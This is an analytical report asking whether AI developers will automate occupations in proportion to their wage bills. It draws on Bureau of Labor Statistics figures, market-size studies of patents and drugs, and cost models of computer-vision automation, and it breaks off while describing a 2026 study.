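# Does AI automation follow the size of an occupation's market?

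## The claim and the terms it uses

Economists who study invention have long argued that it follows the size of the market. An inventor pays the cost of inventing once and recovers it from everyone who buys, so a product with more buyers can repay a larger cost. The tendency of research effort to rise with the revenue a successful invention could earn is called the market-size effect. For artificial intelligence, the same reasoning implies that companies building AI systems will first automate the occupations on which employers spend the most, and will leave small trades alone for years or permanently. If that is right, a watch repairer is better protected from automation than a call-center worker because the market for watch repair is smaller, regardless of how hard watches are to repair.

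The argument has four steps:

1. Automating an occupation's work has a fixed cost.
2. Developers seek profit.
3. The wage bill of the work that a system replaces caps the revenue that the system can earn.
4. So developers serve occupations with small wage bills late or never.

A fixed cost is one the developer pays once, no matter how often customers use the system. Fixed costs include collecting examples of the work, training a model on them, testing it and connecting it to the software a trade already uses. The marginal cost is the cost of one more use, which for software is mostly computing time and some customer support. When fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low, a project's profitability depends largely on how many buyers share the fixed costs.

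In this report, an occupation is a detailed category, such as "Court reporters and simultaneous captioners", in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of jobs. A task is an activity listed under an occupation in O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. For example, the tasks in an older O\*NET entry, *Watch Repairers*, include oiling the moving parts of timepieces and replacing worn parts with lathes, drill presses and hand tools. The distinction between occupations and tasks matters for revenue because a system that takes over only some of an occupation's tasks competes for only some of its pay. An occupation's wage bill is the number of people in it times their average annual pay.

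The third step brings in the wage bill. It assumes that an employer who pays $50,000 a year for a job has no reason to pay more for a system that does the job equally well. Sellers could still earn more than the wage bill if their system does the job better than a person, or if they also sell it abroad, where the US wage bill doesn't measure demand. Demand may also grow as the work gets cheaper. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that productivity gains lower prices, and that customers sometimes respond by buying much more. Competition would reduce sellers' revenue, because rivals would force prices down and leave much of the saving with the employer.

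The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the fixed cost does not shrink along with the occupation. If a tiny trade does simple, well-documented work, automating it may be cheap enough for even a small wage bill to cover. Similarly, "late or never" depends on how far the fixed cost falls over time. Developers reach a small occupation late if the cost eventually falls enough for the wage bill to cover it, and never otherwise.

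### How large and how small occupations are

The latest figures on occupational size come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of US employers with estimates for May 2025. It covers about 830 occupations and 155.5 million jobs. Mean pay is $69,770 a year, so the national wage bill is roughly $10.8 trillion. The largest occupation by headcount is home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million workers, followed by retail salespersons and by fast food and counter workers, with 3.9 million each. The smallest include wood patternmakers (220 workers), timing device assemblers and adjusters (250), wood model makers (280) and farm labor contractors (310).

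The table sets out ten occupations. Headcount and pay are the Bureau's; the wage bill is their product.

| Occupation | Workers | Mean annual pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 3,503,020 | $134,940 | $473 billion |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $36,120 | $156 billion |
| Lawyers | 754,500 | $185,840 | $140 billion |
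| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | $46,590 | $121 billion |
| Radiologists | 26,770 | $381,530 | $10.2 billion |
| Hotel, motel and resort desk clerks | 261,420 | $35,550 | $9.3 billion |
| Court reporters and simultaneous captioners | 12,870 | $78,760 | $1.01 billion |
| Watch and clock repairers | 1,310 | $70,840 | $93 million |
| Wood patternmakers | 220 | $54,240 | $12 million |

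As a group, customer service representatives earn about 1,300 times as much as watch and clock repairers. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system for either occupation had a fixed cost of $10 million. That would be about $4 per customer service representative and about $7,600 per watch and clock repairer.

An occupation's headcount is a poor guide to its wage bill, the total pay of everyone in it. Eight of the ten largest occupations pay below the national average, so ranking by wage bill changes the order at the top. General and operations managers rise from fourth place to first, software developers rise from fifteenth to third, and home health and personal care aides drop from first to fifth. The effect is stronger further down the list. Hotel desk clerks outnumber radiologists almost ten to one but earn less in total. An AI developer who considered only the number of possible users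 would favor the desk clerks, even though the pay at stake in the two markets is about equal.

In this report, a "niche occupation" is one with a US wage bill under $1 billion a year. The cutoff is arbitrary, and court reporters fall just above it. Multiplying out the rest of the Bureau's table puts roughly 200 occupations below it, about a quarter of the total. Since each has a wage bill under $1 billion, together they account for under 2 percent of US wages. Even if the prediction that AI developers will neglect small occupations were entirely correct, that neglect would protect few people from automation.

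These wage bills are rough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a part-time job as one job, but for most occupations it calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. That overstates the wage bill of occupations with many part-timers. But the Bureau's wages exclude overtime pay and the employer's cost of benefits, which an employer would also save by replacing staff. Neither error could close a gap of 1,300 to one, though correcting for part-time work could take court reporters below the $1 billion line.

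### What the occupational data hide

The survey counts only people on a payroll. According to *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, the chapter on the survey in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, it omits the self-employed, the owners of unincorporated firms, household workers and unpaid family workers, along with most of agriculture. Its counts can therefore be far too low. The May 2025 table, for example, includes only 6,500 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers in the United States.

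The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number of self-employed workers in 2025 at 9.8 million, or 5.8 percent of total employment. That share may vary by occupation, and the wage survey misses self-employed workers such as a watchmaker who owns an unincorporated shop. The Bureau does count the self-employed by occupation. It takes the counts from a separate survey of households and distributes them with a crosswalk, a conversion table between two lists of job titles, but this method is imprecise for a trade of a thousand people.

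Small occupations are also hard to measure, even when their members are on a payroll. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* estimated that there were 1,880 watch and clock repairers, with a relative standard error of 14.5 percent. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1,350 to 2,410. The 2025 estimate of 1,310 lies just below that interval, but it has its own sampling error. The apparent 30 percent decline in two years may therefore be partly or mostly noise, and it isn't enough to show that automation reduced employment.

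Some trades have no row of their own in the wage survey. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, an occupation gets its own category only if the Bureau or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. Other workers go into a residual category whose title ends in "All Other", even if their work is quite distinct. Chimney sweeps, for example, fall under "Building Cleaning Workers, All Other" (*Chimney Sweeper Career*, on the careers site MyMajors), along with duct cleaners, hand rug cleaners and building pressure washers. The whole category has 17,210 workers and a wage bill of about $800 million. Chimney sweeps' share of that wage bill cannot be worked out from the survey.

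This is a particular problem for the market-size argument, because the smallest trades should show the effect most clearly. It also affects research on tasks. O\*NET holds no data for "All Other" titles such as *Precision Instrument and Equipment Repairers, All Other*, so a study that scores occupations by their O\*NET tasks cannot score this category, which covers 9,400 people.

Some residual categories are large. "Physicians, All Other" includes 342,720 doctors and has a wage bill of about $90 billion. The boundaries of named occupations are also a matter of choice. Home health aides and personal care aides are separate occupations in the classification, but they top the headcount ranking partly because the Bureau publishes them as one. A test that treats each occupation as a market depends on all of these decisions, which statisticians made for reasons unrelated to AI.

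### Three meanings of "untouched"

People who say that AI has left an occupation untouched may mean that nobody has built an AI product for it, that its workers do not use AI, or that AI cannot do the work. The market-size argument is directly about the first meaning, since it describes what developers choose to build. It applies to the other two only if workers need a product made for their occupation before AI can help them.

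A dedicated product is an AI system built and sold for the work of a particular occupation. Patents, start-up funding and the tasks on which AI laboratories train their models are all evidence of efforts to build such products. Patents and funding come early and reflect intentions, so they can exist for an occupation that never gets a working system. It is harder to show that an occupation has no product, since software for jewelry stores might well include something for watch repairers.

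Measuring use requires different evidence, such as surveys of workers or records of what people ask AI systems to do. A watch repairer who has a general chatbot draft a cost estimate is using AI, although no company designed the chatbot for watch repair. Small occupations are also hard to study through surveys, because a random sample of 100,000 US employees would contain, on average, less than one watch and clock repairer. Records of conversations can be far larger than any survey, but they show the task more clearly than the user's occupation.

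The best evidence of capability is a direct test in which an AI system does an occupation's tasks and practitioners grade the results. Few of the 830 occupations are likely to get such a test soon, so researchers often rely on exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or affect. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that most of these scores measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. A high score is not evidence that anyone has built or used AI to do the work.

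In the same review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that higher-wage occupations tend to be more exposed to AI across the studies they compare. This complicates every test of the argument, because pay is one of the two factors in the wage bill. If developers turn out to favor occupations with large wage bills, they may be seeking revenue, or they may be automating what the technology does well, which is often well-paid desk work.

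### The rival predictions

The second possibility is a separate theory, in which effort follows technological opportunity. Technological opportunity is the amount of invention that a dollar of research buys in a given field, whatever the size of the market. It is high where work is already done on a computer, examples are plentiful and a machine can check the answer. If this theory is right, developers will first automate the work that is easiest to automate, in both large and small occupations, and leave harder work until later even where the wage bill is enormous.

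The other rival view starts from general-purpose models, which are AI systems, such as large language models, that one company trains once and people then apply to many kinds of work. If one model acquires the abilities that hundreds of occupations use, its developer never has to decide whether automating watch repair or court reporting is worth the expense. AI improves at the tasks of small occupations through spillovers, which are gains that come from development work aimed at other tasks. On this view, AI reaches all occupations at roughly the same time, whatever their wage bills.

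Customer service representatives and watch repairers are an obvious pair for illustrating the market-size effect, but comparing them can't test it against opportunity. Customer service representatives mostly talk and type, while watch repairers work with lathes and hand tools, so both theories predict that customer service will be automated first. Even someone who expects general-purpose models to reach every occupation would not be surprised if a language model helped with a complaint before it repaired a watch.

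Correspondence clerks make a better comparison. They answer letters and other written inquiries, so their work overlaps heavily with customer service. But there are only 4,290 of them, and their wage bill is about $206 million, less than a five-hundredth of that for customer service representatives. The market-size argument implies that AI should reach the clerks much later than the representatives, whereas both rivals imply that it should reach them at about the same time. However, a company that builds a system for customer service can sell it to the clerks' employers with few changes. If it does, AI will reach the clerks early despite their small wage bill, and a defender of the market-size argument can reply that they were always part of a larger market. The argument therefore makes a firm prediction about a small occupation only if its tasks differ enough from those of larger occupations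 to need costly development of their own.

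## Why larger markets attract more invention

Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for the market-size effect in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), a study of American patents. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, traces the case to the premises that many people can invent and that they turn to problems that pay. Larger markets then attract more of them, partly because a successful invention earns more there and partly because, when more people work on something, someone with a talent for inventing more often happens upon one of its problems. This second effect would favor large occupations even if nobody cared about profit. Millions of people have handled customer complaints and could think of ways to automate the job, but few have opened a watch and could do the same for watch repair.

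In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) argued against the view that inventions appear whenever science and earlier inventions make them possible. He agreed that every new idea builds on older ones, but pointed out that this doesn't explain why some ideas lie unused for years, or why only some possible inventions ever appear.

Schmookler's clearest evidence came from railroads. For about a century, patents on railroad equipment and structures rose and fell with railroad investment. Railroad stock prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and all three then began a long decline as cars and trucks took over the traffic. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did. Much of that lag was the Patent Office's processing time, so Schmookler concluded only that the two moved together. Still, the inventions are unlikely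 to have caused the investment booms, because they came no earlier.

In the 1966 book, Schmookler also compared the number of patents on equipment for up to 23 industries, including glass, sugar and tobacco, with each industry's capital investment. An industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents, and investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation. The pattern was much weaker when he sorted patents by the industry that made the inventions, because companies in fields such as chemicals and electronics had more knowledge to draw on and invented more per dollar of sales. Schmookler argued that demand determined which industries companies invented for, while technological opportunity largely determined which companies did the inventing.

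Scherer repeated the comparison with many more industries. Four students examined 15,112 patents that 443 large US companies had received between June 1976 and March 1977, and recorded which industries were likely to use each invention. An industry with 1 percent more investment had about 0.7 percent more equipment patents, but investment accounted for only 38 percent of the variation. Scherer had to drop 31 of the 245 industries from this calculation because he had found no equipment patents for them. Those industries matter most to a claim that inventors neglect some industries, although a sample covering more than ten months might have included patents for some of them.

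Neither study settles whether larger markets cause more invention. New products create sales, so a field may have a large market because people have invented a lot for it. A field where invention is easy may also have more inventions and more sales.

### A model of research and revenue

Two economists, Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, turned the argument into a small model in 2004 and tested it on prescription drugs. In the model, each person needs only one drug and spends a fixed share of income on it, γ (gamma). If the people who need a particular drug have a combined income of Y, and the drug costs p per unit, then each year they buy

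X = γY / p

units. Y grows if more people need the drug or if those people become richer. A disease with many sufferers can therefore be a small market. Michael Kremer, an economist whom Acemoglu and Linn cite, explains the shortage of research on malaria this way.

One company owns the best version of each drug. Every invention multiplies the drug's quality by λ (lambda), a number greater than 1, so the best version is λ times as good as the next best. Both cost $1 per unit to make. The owner of the next-best version would cut its price to $1 before giving up its customers, and at that price it is as good a deal as the best version at λ dollars. The leader can therefore charge up to

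p = λ

and keep the whole market. It makes λ − 1 on every unit. Acemoglu and Linn give its yearly profit, π, as

π = (λ − 1)γY

By the paper's demand equation, the leader sells γY/λ units, so the profit should be (λ − 1)γY/λ. Leaving the constant λ out of the denominator doesn't affect the conclusions, because profit rises in proportion to Y either way.

Other companies can do research to overtake the leader. Each dollar they spend yields δ (delta) inventions on average, so research spending of z dollars a year produces

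n = δz

inventions a year. δ is the model's measure of technological opportunity, and it can differ from one drug to another. An invention costs 1/δ dollars on average, which corresponds to the fixed cost of automating an occupation.

A new leader collects π every year until someone overtakes it, which happens at an average rate of n times a year. If the interest rate is r, the leader's position is worth

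V = π / (r + n)

More research by rivals makes V smaller, because the leader can expect to lose the market sooner.

Anyone may start doing research. A dollar buys δ inventions, each worth V, so as long as δV is more than a dollar, more companies join in. Their research raises n and lowers V until δV = 1. Substituting the formula for V gives δπ = r + n, and substituting the formula for π gives the model's main result:

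n = max{δ(λ − 1)γY − r, 0}

The zero is there because companies can't do a negative amount of research. If the first expression is below zero, they do none.

Suppose δ(λ − 1)γ is 0.001 per million dollars of Y and the interest rate is 5 percent. A market of $1 billion gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 inventions a year. A market of $40 million gets none, because 0.04 − 0.05 is negative.

| Buyers' combined income (Y) | Inventions per year | Average wait for an invention |
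|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.95 | 1 year |
| $200 million | 0.15 | 7 years |
| $100 million | 0.05 | 20 years |
| $60 million | 0.01 | 100 years |
| $40 million | 0 | No inventions |

With these numbers, the cutoff is $50 million. Below it, research loses money even for a company that would keep its lead forever, because the profits would be worth less than the average cost of an invention. Just above it, inventions come decades apart. In the automation argument, occupations with markets below the cutoff are never automated, and those just above it are automated late. Invention also falls faster than market size. A $100 million market is a tenth the size of a $1 billion market but attracts only about a nineteenth as many inventions.

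The cutoff depends on δ as well as on Y. If research were ten times as productive for the $40 million market and a tenth as productive for the $1 billion market, the smaller market would get 0.35 inventions a year, seven times the larger market's 0.05. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that differences in δ could be the main reason research varies across drugs, with market size having only a small effect, and they treat this as an empirical question.

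The model also assumes that companies can aim their research at a particular drug. In practice, research sometimes leads to a different drug than intended, as when work on high blood pressure and angina led to Viagra. Acemoglu and Linn say their results hold even if much research is random in this way. But if companies couldn't aim their research at all, the size of any one market wouldn't affect which inventions appeared.

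### Evidence from prescription drugs

To test the model, Acemoglu and Linn needed markets that had grown or shrunk for reasons unrelated to science, so they used the aging of the baby boom generation. Between 1970 and 2000, baby boomers and their incomes moved from the younger age groups into the middle-aged ones. As a result, markets for drugs that young people use shrank, and markets for drugs that middle-aged people use grew.

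Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories, such as antibiotics and contraceptives. They used a household survey covering 1996 to 1998 to calculate the share of income that people of each age spent on each category. They held those shares fixed and multiplied them by each age group's total income in each five-year period. This gave them each category's "potential market", the size its market would have been if only the population and its income had changed. They counted the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in each category and period. Because they followed each category over time, lasting differences in δ between categories couldn't distort the result.

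A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with 3.8 percent more new non-generic drugs (standard error 1.2). The effect was similar for drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market, and much larger for generics, which copy existing drugs.

A 4 percent rise in new drugs for every 1 percent of growth in the potential market looks far too large, since the model's prediction is roughly 1 percent when the interest rate is low. Acemoglu and Linn explain the gap by arguing that actual markets changed much more than potential ones. In a survey of doctors, they found that actual use of a drug category rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in its potential market. If that holds for the whole period, new drugs increased roughly in proportion to the actual market, which means an elasticity of about 1. But the conversion is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.6, and some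 of the extra use may have come from the new drugs themselves, which is part of the problem that the baby boom was meant to solve.

Earlier drafts of the paper have different headline numbers. In October 2003, Acemoglu and Linn (2003) reported an effect of 4 to 6 percent on all new drugs, including generics. In the January 2004 draft of *Market Size in Innovation*, they reported a 5 percent effect on non-generic drugs, using a different statistical method and comparing approvals with the size of the potential market five years later. In that draft, the current market had no statistically significant effect on non-generic drugs. The published figure of about 4 percent is for the current market.

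The paper's main estimates give more weight to categories with higher spending, so small markets count for less. When Acemoglu and Linn weighted all categories equally as a robustness check, the effect on non-generic drugs fell to 1.8 percent and was no longer statistically significant, although the effect on drugs with new ingredients rose to 4.6 percent. Leaving out antibiotics also cut the effect on non-generic drugs to a statistically insignificant 1.7 percent.

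Acemoglu and Linn measured how companies divide their research among drugs, and they also warn that total research may respond quite differently to the size of the total market. When they stopped adjusting for changes that affected all drugs at once, the estimate for non-generics dropped from 3.8 to 0.22, partly because other things were changing over the period. Similarly, a large occupation could draw AI developers away from smaller ones without much increasing overall automation.

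Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014). They measured each disease's market by worldwide drug sales and used only the growth they could predict from deaths from the disease and national income. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, so a market that grows by 10 percent gets about 2.3 percent more new drugs. On average, it took $2.5 billion in additional revenue to support one new drug. They suggest the effect may be weak because new products compete with each other and reduce profit margins, or because companies develop the easiest drugs first and each further one costs more. Either could happen with AI products.

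Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile these estimates in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a University of Southern California review. They converted Acemoglu and Linn's results to an elasticity of 1 to 1.5 for the actual market. They also adjusted the result of Dubois and colleagues to a range of 0.23 to 0.58 for US revenue, because US sales earn higher margins than sales elsewhere and so probably matter more to drug companies. Even that range may be too low, since Dubois and colleagues had to estimate much of each drug's revenue for years without data, and errors in those estimates could have hidden part of the effect.

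Filson and colleagues conclude that the typical long-run elasticity for US revenue is between 0.25 and 1.5. They exclude an estimate of 2.8 from the period after Medicare began covering prescription drugs in 2006. They classify it as a short-run effect because, they argue, higher revenue sets off a burst of research, which increases competition and makes later research less attractive. That reasoning comes from a model Filson published in 2012, so the upper end of the range is partly a matter of judgment. All the studies they consider credible find a positive effect.

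Filson and colleagues also criticize the kind of comparison Schmookler made between industries. They argue that comparing high-revenue and low-revenue drug classes at one point in time is a poor way to estimate the elasticity, because some classes offer better technological opportunities. Comparing AI products for large and small occupations poses the same difficulty, and there has been no event like the baby boom to change the size of some occupations for reasons unrelated to technology.

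### From percentages to very small markets

An elasticity here is the percentage change in inventions that goes with a 1 percent change in market size. For a market one-hundredth the size of another, the ratio of inventions is 0.01 raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.23, the smaller market gets 35 percent as many inventions as the larger one, and at 1 it gets 1 percent as many.

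| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Inventions in a market 1/100 the size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues | 35% as many |
| 0.69 | Scherer, equipment patents | 4% as many |
| 1 | Acemoglu and Linn, actual market | 1% as many |
| 1.5 | Filson and colleagues, top of range | 0.1% as many |

The gap in total pay between customer service representatives and watch repairers is even larger, at about 1,300 to one. With an elasticity of 0.23, watch repair would get about 19 percent as many AI products as customer service, but with an elasticity of 1, it would get less than 0.1 percent as many. Both elasticities come from serious studies of the same industry, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether developers will neglect small trades.

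None of the drug studies observed anything like this, because they measured what happened when large markets became somewhat larger or smaller. The average category in Acemoglu and Linn's data had annual sales of about $3.9 billion in 1999, and they excluded drugs for rare diseases. Filson and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind may not hold outside the range of revenues they are based on.

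Using an elasticity below 1 at every scale also creates a logical problem. If a market one-hundredth the size gets 35 percent as many inventions, dividing one large market into a hundred small ones would produce 35 times as many inventions in total. That might make sense if the small markets needed different products, but it can't be true if a statistician has merely divided an occupation into a hundred categories.

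In theory, the elasticity should rise as a market gets smaller. In the numerical example above, it is about 1 for the $1 billion market, 2 for the $100 million market and 6 for the $60 million market, because the same percentage loss of revenue takes a larger share of what is left after interest in a smaller market. Similarly, in Filson's 2012 model, price controls can stop research completely for diseases with few patients, because those diseases attract little research to begin with. Abbott and Vernon's model, also covered in the review, has an elasticity of about 0.6 for modest price cuts and 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent. If AI development works the same way, extrapolating from large occupations will overstate the prospects for automating small ones.

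These are simulations, however, and depend on how much a drug costs to develop. Acemoglu and Linn cite an estimate of about $800 million per new drug. An AI product that cost a thousandth of that could pay for itself in a far smaller market, so the market size below which invention stops would be much lower.

### What the Orphan Drug Act did for small markets

The market for rare-disease drugs more closely resembles that of a niche occupation. In 1983 the US Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act to encourage companies to develop these drugs. The law generally applies to diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. It bars competitors from selling the same drug for the same disease for seven years, and gives the company a tax credit for part of the cost of clinical trials.

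The Act's tax credit raises δ from the company's point of view, because each dollar of its own money buys more research, but it doesn't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. If the government paid half of all research costs in the earlier example, the cutoff would fall from $50 million to $25 million. The $40 million market, which previously got no inventions, would get one about every 33 years. A subsidy can therefore lead companies to invest in a small market they would otherwise ignore, while still leaving it with very little research.

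According to Acemoglu and Linn, the economists Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel found in 2003 that after the Act, deaths among people with rare diseases declined relative to deaths from other diseases. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel attributed this to the new incentives. Deaths are an indirect measure of invention, since better diagnosis or care could also have reduced them. But the finding fits the idea that companies had neglected rare diseases because research on them didn't pay, not only because the science was too hard.

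The market for flu vaccines grew in revenue after Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began covering the full cost of flu shots in 1993. In a 2004 study discussed by Filson and colleagues, the economist Amy Finkelstein found that companies started no clinical trials of new flu vaccines in 1983–1986 but started three a year in 1996–1999. Half of the people on Medicare were already getting the shot before the change, and that share rose by at most 15 percentage points. A moderate increase in revenue may have been enough to make research on new flu vaccines worthwhile, although scientific progress in the decade between the two periods could also have helped.

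### Scarce workers and plentiful workers

Drug companies sell to patients, and more patients mean more sales. Automation is more complicated, because employers buy it to avoid paying workers. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention", and that inventors will try to economize on whatever has become expensive. On this view, high wages attract labor-saving inventions, and wages are often high because workers are scarce.

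*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) reviews several historical versions of this idea. H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the 19th century because labor was scarcer in the United States. Robert Allen makes a similar argument about cotton-spinning machines, which spread quickly in 18th-century Britain but slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and the machines saved less money. Mark Elvin suggests that cheap labor is also why people in China abandoned a sophisticated spinning wheel they had used for hemp in the 14th century and never adapted it to cotton.

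But a scarcity of workers also discourages invention, because fewer people can use a new tool and high wages leave employers with less profit to invest. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates the two forces. The price effect encourages inventions for scarce factors of production, such as a scarce type of worker, because the goods those workers make sell for more. The market-size effect encourages inventions for plentiful factors. The strength of each effect depends on how easily one factor can replace another.

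The inventions in that theory make a type of worker more productive. *Directed Technological Change*, a set of lecture slides (Acemoglu 2016), describes the basic case, in which some technologies complement skilled workers and others complement unskilled ones. For example, if a company sells diagnostic software to watch repairers, every additional repairer is a potential customer. A company that sells a machine to replace the repairers needs employers who are paying enough in wages to want one.

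Acemoglu worked out the general condition in the 2010 paper. Let L be the number of workers, Z the other things that production requires, such as land and machines, and θ (theta) the level of technology. In Acemoglu's main version of the model, a company that supplies technology chooses θ to maximize

G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ)

where G is the part of production that depends on the technology and C is what the technology costs to create. At the best choice, a small improvement in technology adds as much to G as it adds to C. Suppose L then falls. If technology and workers are substitutes, an improvement is now worth more, because there are fewer workers to do the job without it, and θ rises. If they are complements, an improvement is worth less, because fewer workers can take advantage of it, and θ falls.

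Acemoglu calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if improving it lowers the value of what an additional worker produces, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it raises that value. Labor scarcity encourages progress in the first kind and discourages it in the second. Under certain conditions, a minimum wage above the market wage has the same effects.

Economic models in which machines take over workers' tasks tend to fall into the labor-saving group, and AI that does an occupation's work without people fits that description. But Acemoglu notes that wages have risen over the long run as technology has improved, which suggests that most technology has complemented labor. The same AI model could save labor or complement it, because a developer may sell it as an assistant to one occupation and as a replacement for another.

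The market for a technology that replaces workers depends on the occupation's wage bill, and a shortage of workers can raise or lower it. If an occupation loses 10 percent of its workers and pay rises by 20 percent, the wage bill grows by 8 percent. If pay rises by only 5 percent, the wage bill shrinks by 5.5 percent. A small, shrinking occupation could therefore become a more or less attractive target for automation, depending on how badly employers need the work done.

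Radiologists and hotel desk clerks have nearly equal wage bills, but automating radiologists offers a developer more. If an AI system could fully replace either group, and cost $10,000 a year per replaced worker to install and support, the net savings would be about $9.9 billion a year for radiologists but only $6.7 billion for desk clerks, because there are many more clerks to replace. If the system cost $40,000 per worker, replacing a desk clerk would lose money, while replacing a radiologist would still save more than $340,000 a year.

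## The fixed cost of automating one task

In Acemoglu and Linn's model, invention stops in markets below a certain size. Where that cutoff falls for AI depends on what it costs to automate a piece of work. A system pays for itself if

wage bill × share of work automated × share of the saving the seller keeps × years of use > fixed cost + running costs

The wage bill here covers only the workers whose employers buy the system. An employer that builds a system for its own use keeps the whole saving, so the third term is 1. A company that sells the system must leave part of the saving to its customers.

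### One bakery and three trades

In 2024, Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied this reasoning to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They give the example of a small bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Bakers look over their ingredients to make sure nothing has spoiled, and O\*NET data imply that checking food quality is about 6 percent of the job. A camera and a trained model could in theory do the checking. The bakery would save at most

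5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

Svanberg and colleagues estimate the engineering cost of a vision system at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They assume a system lasts five years and discount future money at 5 percent a year, so five years of savings are worth about 4.55 times one year's. Under these assumptions, the bakery would spend $2.9 million to save $65,000, and it would need about 220 bakers to break even.

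They also consider a "bare-bones" project, in which data and computing are free and two engineers work on the system part-time. It would cost about $720,000 over five years, and a bakery would still need 55 bakers to recover that cost.

Running costs hardly matter. Svanberg and colleagues assume that replacing an hour of human work takes an hour of computing, at about 40 cents, which comes to $240 a year for the bakery. This is a deliberate overestimate, since the chip they have in mind can classify almost 14,000 images a second.

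The calculation would be very different for a company that sold the same system to every bakery in the country. The table compares the single bakery with three whole occupations. For bakers, it assumes 200,000 workers at the same $48,000, for illustration. The other two wage bills come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures given earlier. To isolate the effect of size, the table assumes that a camera could take over 6 percent of the work in every case. That is roughly the share of an average task, since O\*NET lists about 19 tasks per occupation. The table also assumes that the seller keeps a quarter of the saving and that every employer buys the system.

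| Users | Wage bill | Saving per year | Share kept | Income over five years | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bakery, building its own | $240,000 | $14,400 | 100% | $65,000 | $2.9 million |
| All bakers | $9.6 billion | $576 million | 25% | $655 million | $34 million |
| Watch and clock repairers | $93 million | $5.6 million | 25% | $6.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Wood patternmakers | $12 million | $716,000 | 25% | $0.8 million | $2.9 million |

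The costs include engineering and computing but not the collection of training images, which can be expensive.

On these assumptions, the system recovers its cost even for watch repairers, one of the smallest occupations in the country. The break-even wage bill for an average task is about $42 million, far below the $1 billion threshold for niche occupations. Only the very smallest occupations, such as wood patternmakers, fall below the break-even level.

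The weak point is the assumption that every employer buys the system. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that any vendor could win more than a fraction of a market, and they cite a sales blog's report that sellers of business software close as few as 20 percent of their deals. If only a fifth of employers bought the system, the break-even wage bill would rise to about $210 million. It would still be well worth serving bakers at that level, but not watch repairers. The vendor would also have to pay for sales calls, and a trade of one-person shops requires many calls per dollar of wages.

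Whether automating part of wood patternmakers' work is profitable depends on who collects the saving. Automating 6 percent of their work would save their employers about $3.3 million over five years, slightly more than the system costs. The employers would gain if they could join together to build it, but a seller that kept a quarter of the saving would lose $2 million.

### Which vision tasks are worth automating

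To extend the bakery calculation to the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues went through the tasks in O\*NET by hand and found 420 that computer vision might do. They asked people familiar with each task how often a worker could get it wrong and still be considered qualified. They used the answers to estimate the cost of building a system that accurate, then compared it with what each US firm pays people to do the task, including benefits.

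Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming. If each firm had to build its own systems, only 23 percent of that pay went to tasks worth automating. About 36 percent of jobs had at least one vision task, but only 8 percent had one worth automating.

Each further tenfold cut in the cost of a system would make only a limited number of additional vision tasks worth automating, because the tasks vary so widely in the pay they involve. Some involve so little pay at any one firm that even a $1,000 system would lose money, while others would justify spending more than $100 million. No single change in the cost assumptions, not even an 80 percent cut in engineering costs, raised the 23 percent above 33 percent. The bare-bones project raised it to 49 percent.

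Svanberg and colleagues calculate that even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. A company the size of Walmart would still lack the scale to automate 15 percent of its vision tasks. But if one system could do a given task for the entire country, tasks accounting for 88 percent of vision-task pay would be worth automating.

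These estimates assume that a system is worth having only if it matches a competent worker. In practice, an employer might buy a cheaper system that handles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to people.

### Why the last few percent of accuracy cost so much

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, March 2026) added this option. Its model covers the same 420 tasks, from 263 occupations, and lets each employer choose how accurate a system to build. The employer automates each task fully, partly or not at all, whichever is cheapest.

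The model's inputs are how accurate a system has to be, how much human work it saves at each level of accuracy, and what each level costs.

For the first, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people, whom they call domain experts. These were US adults on the survey site Prolific who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. The respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes on a task and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. Each task got about ten answers on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated how many separate judgments a task involves, how many possible answers each judgment has, and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers checked its estimates.

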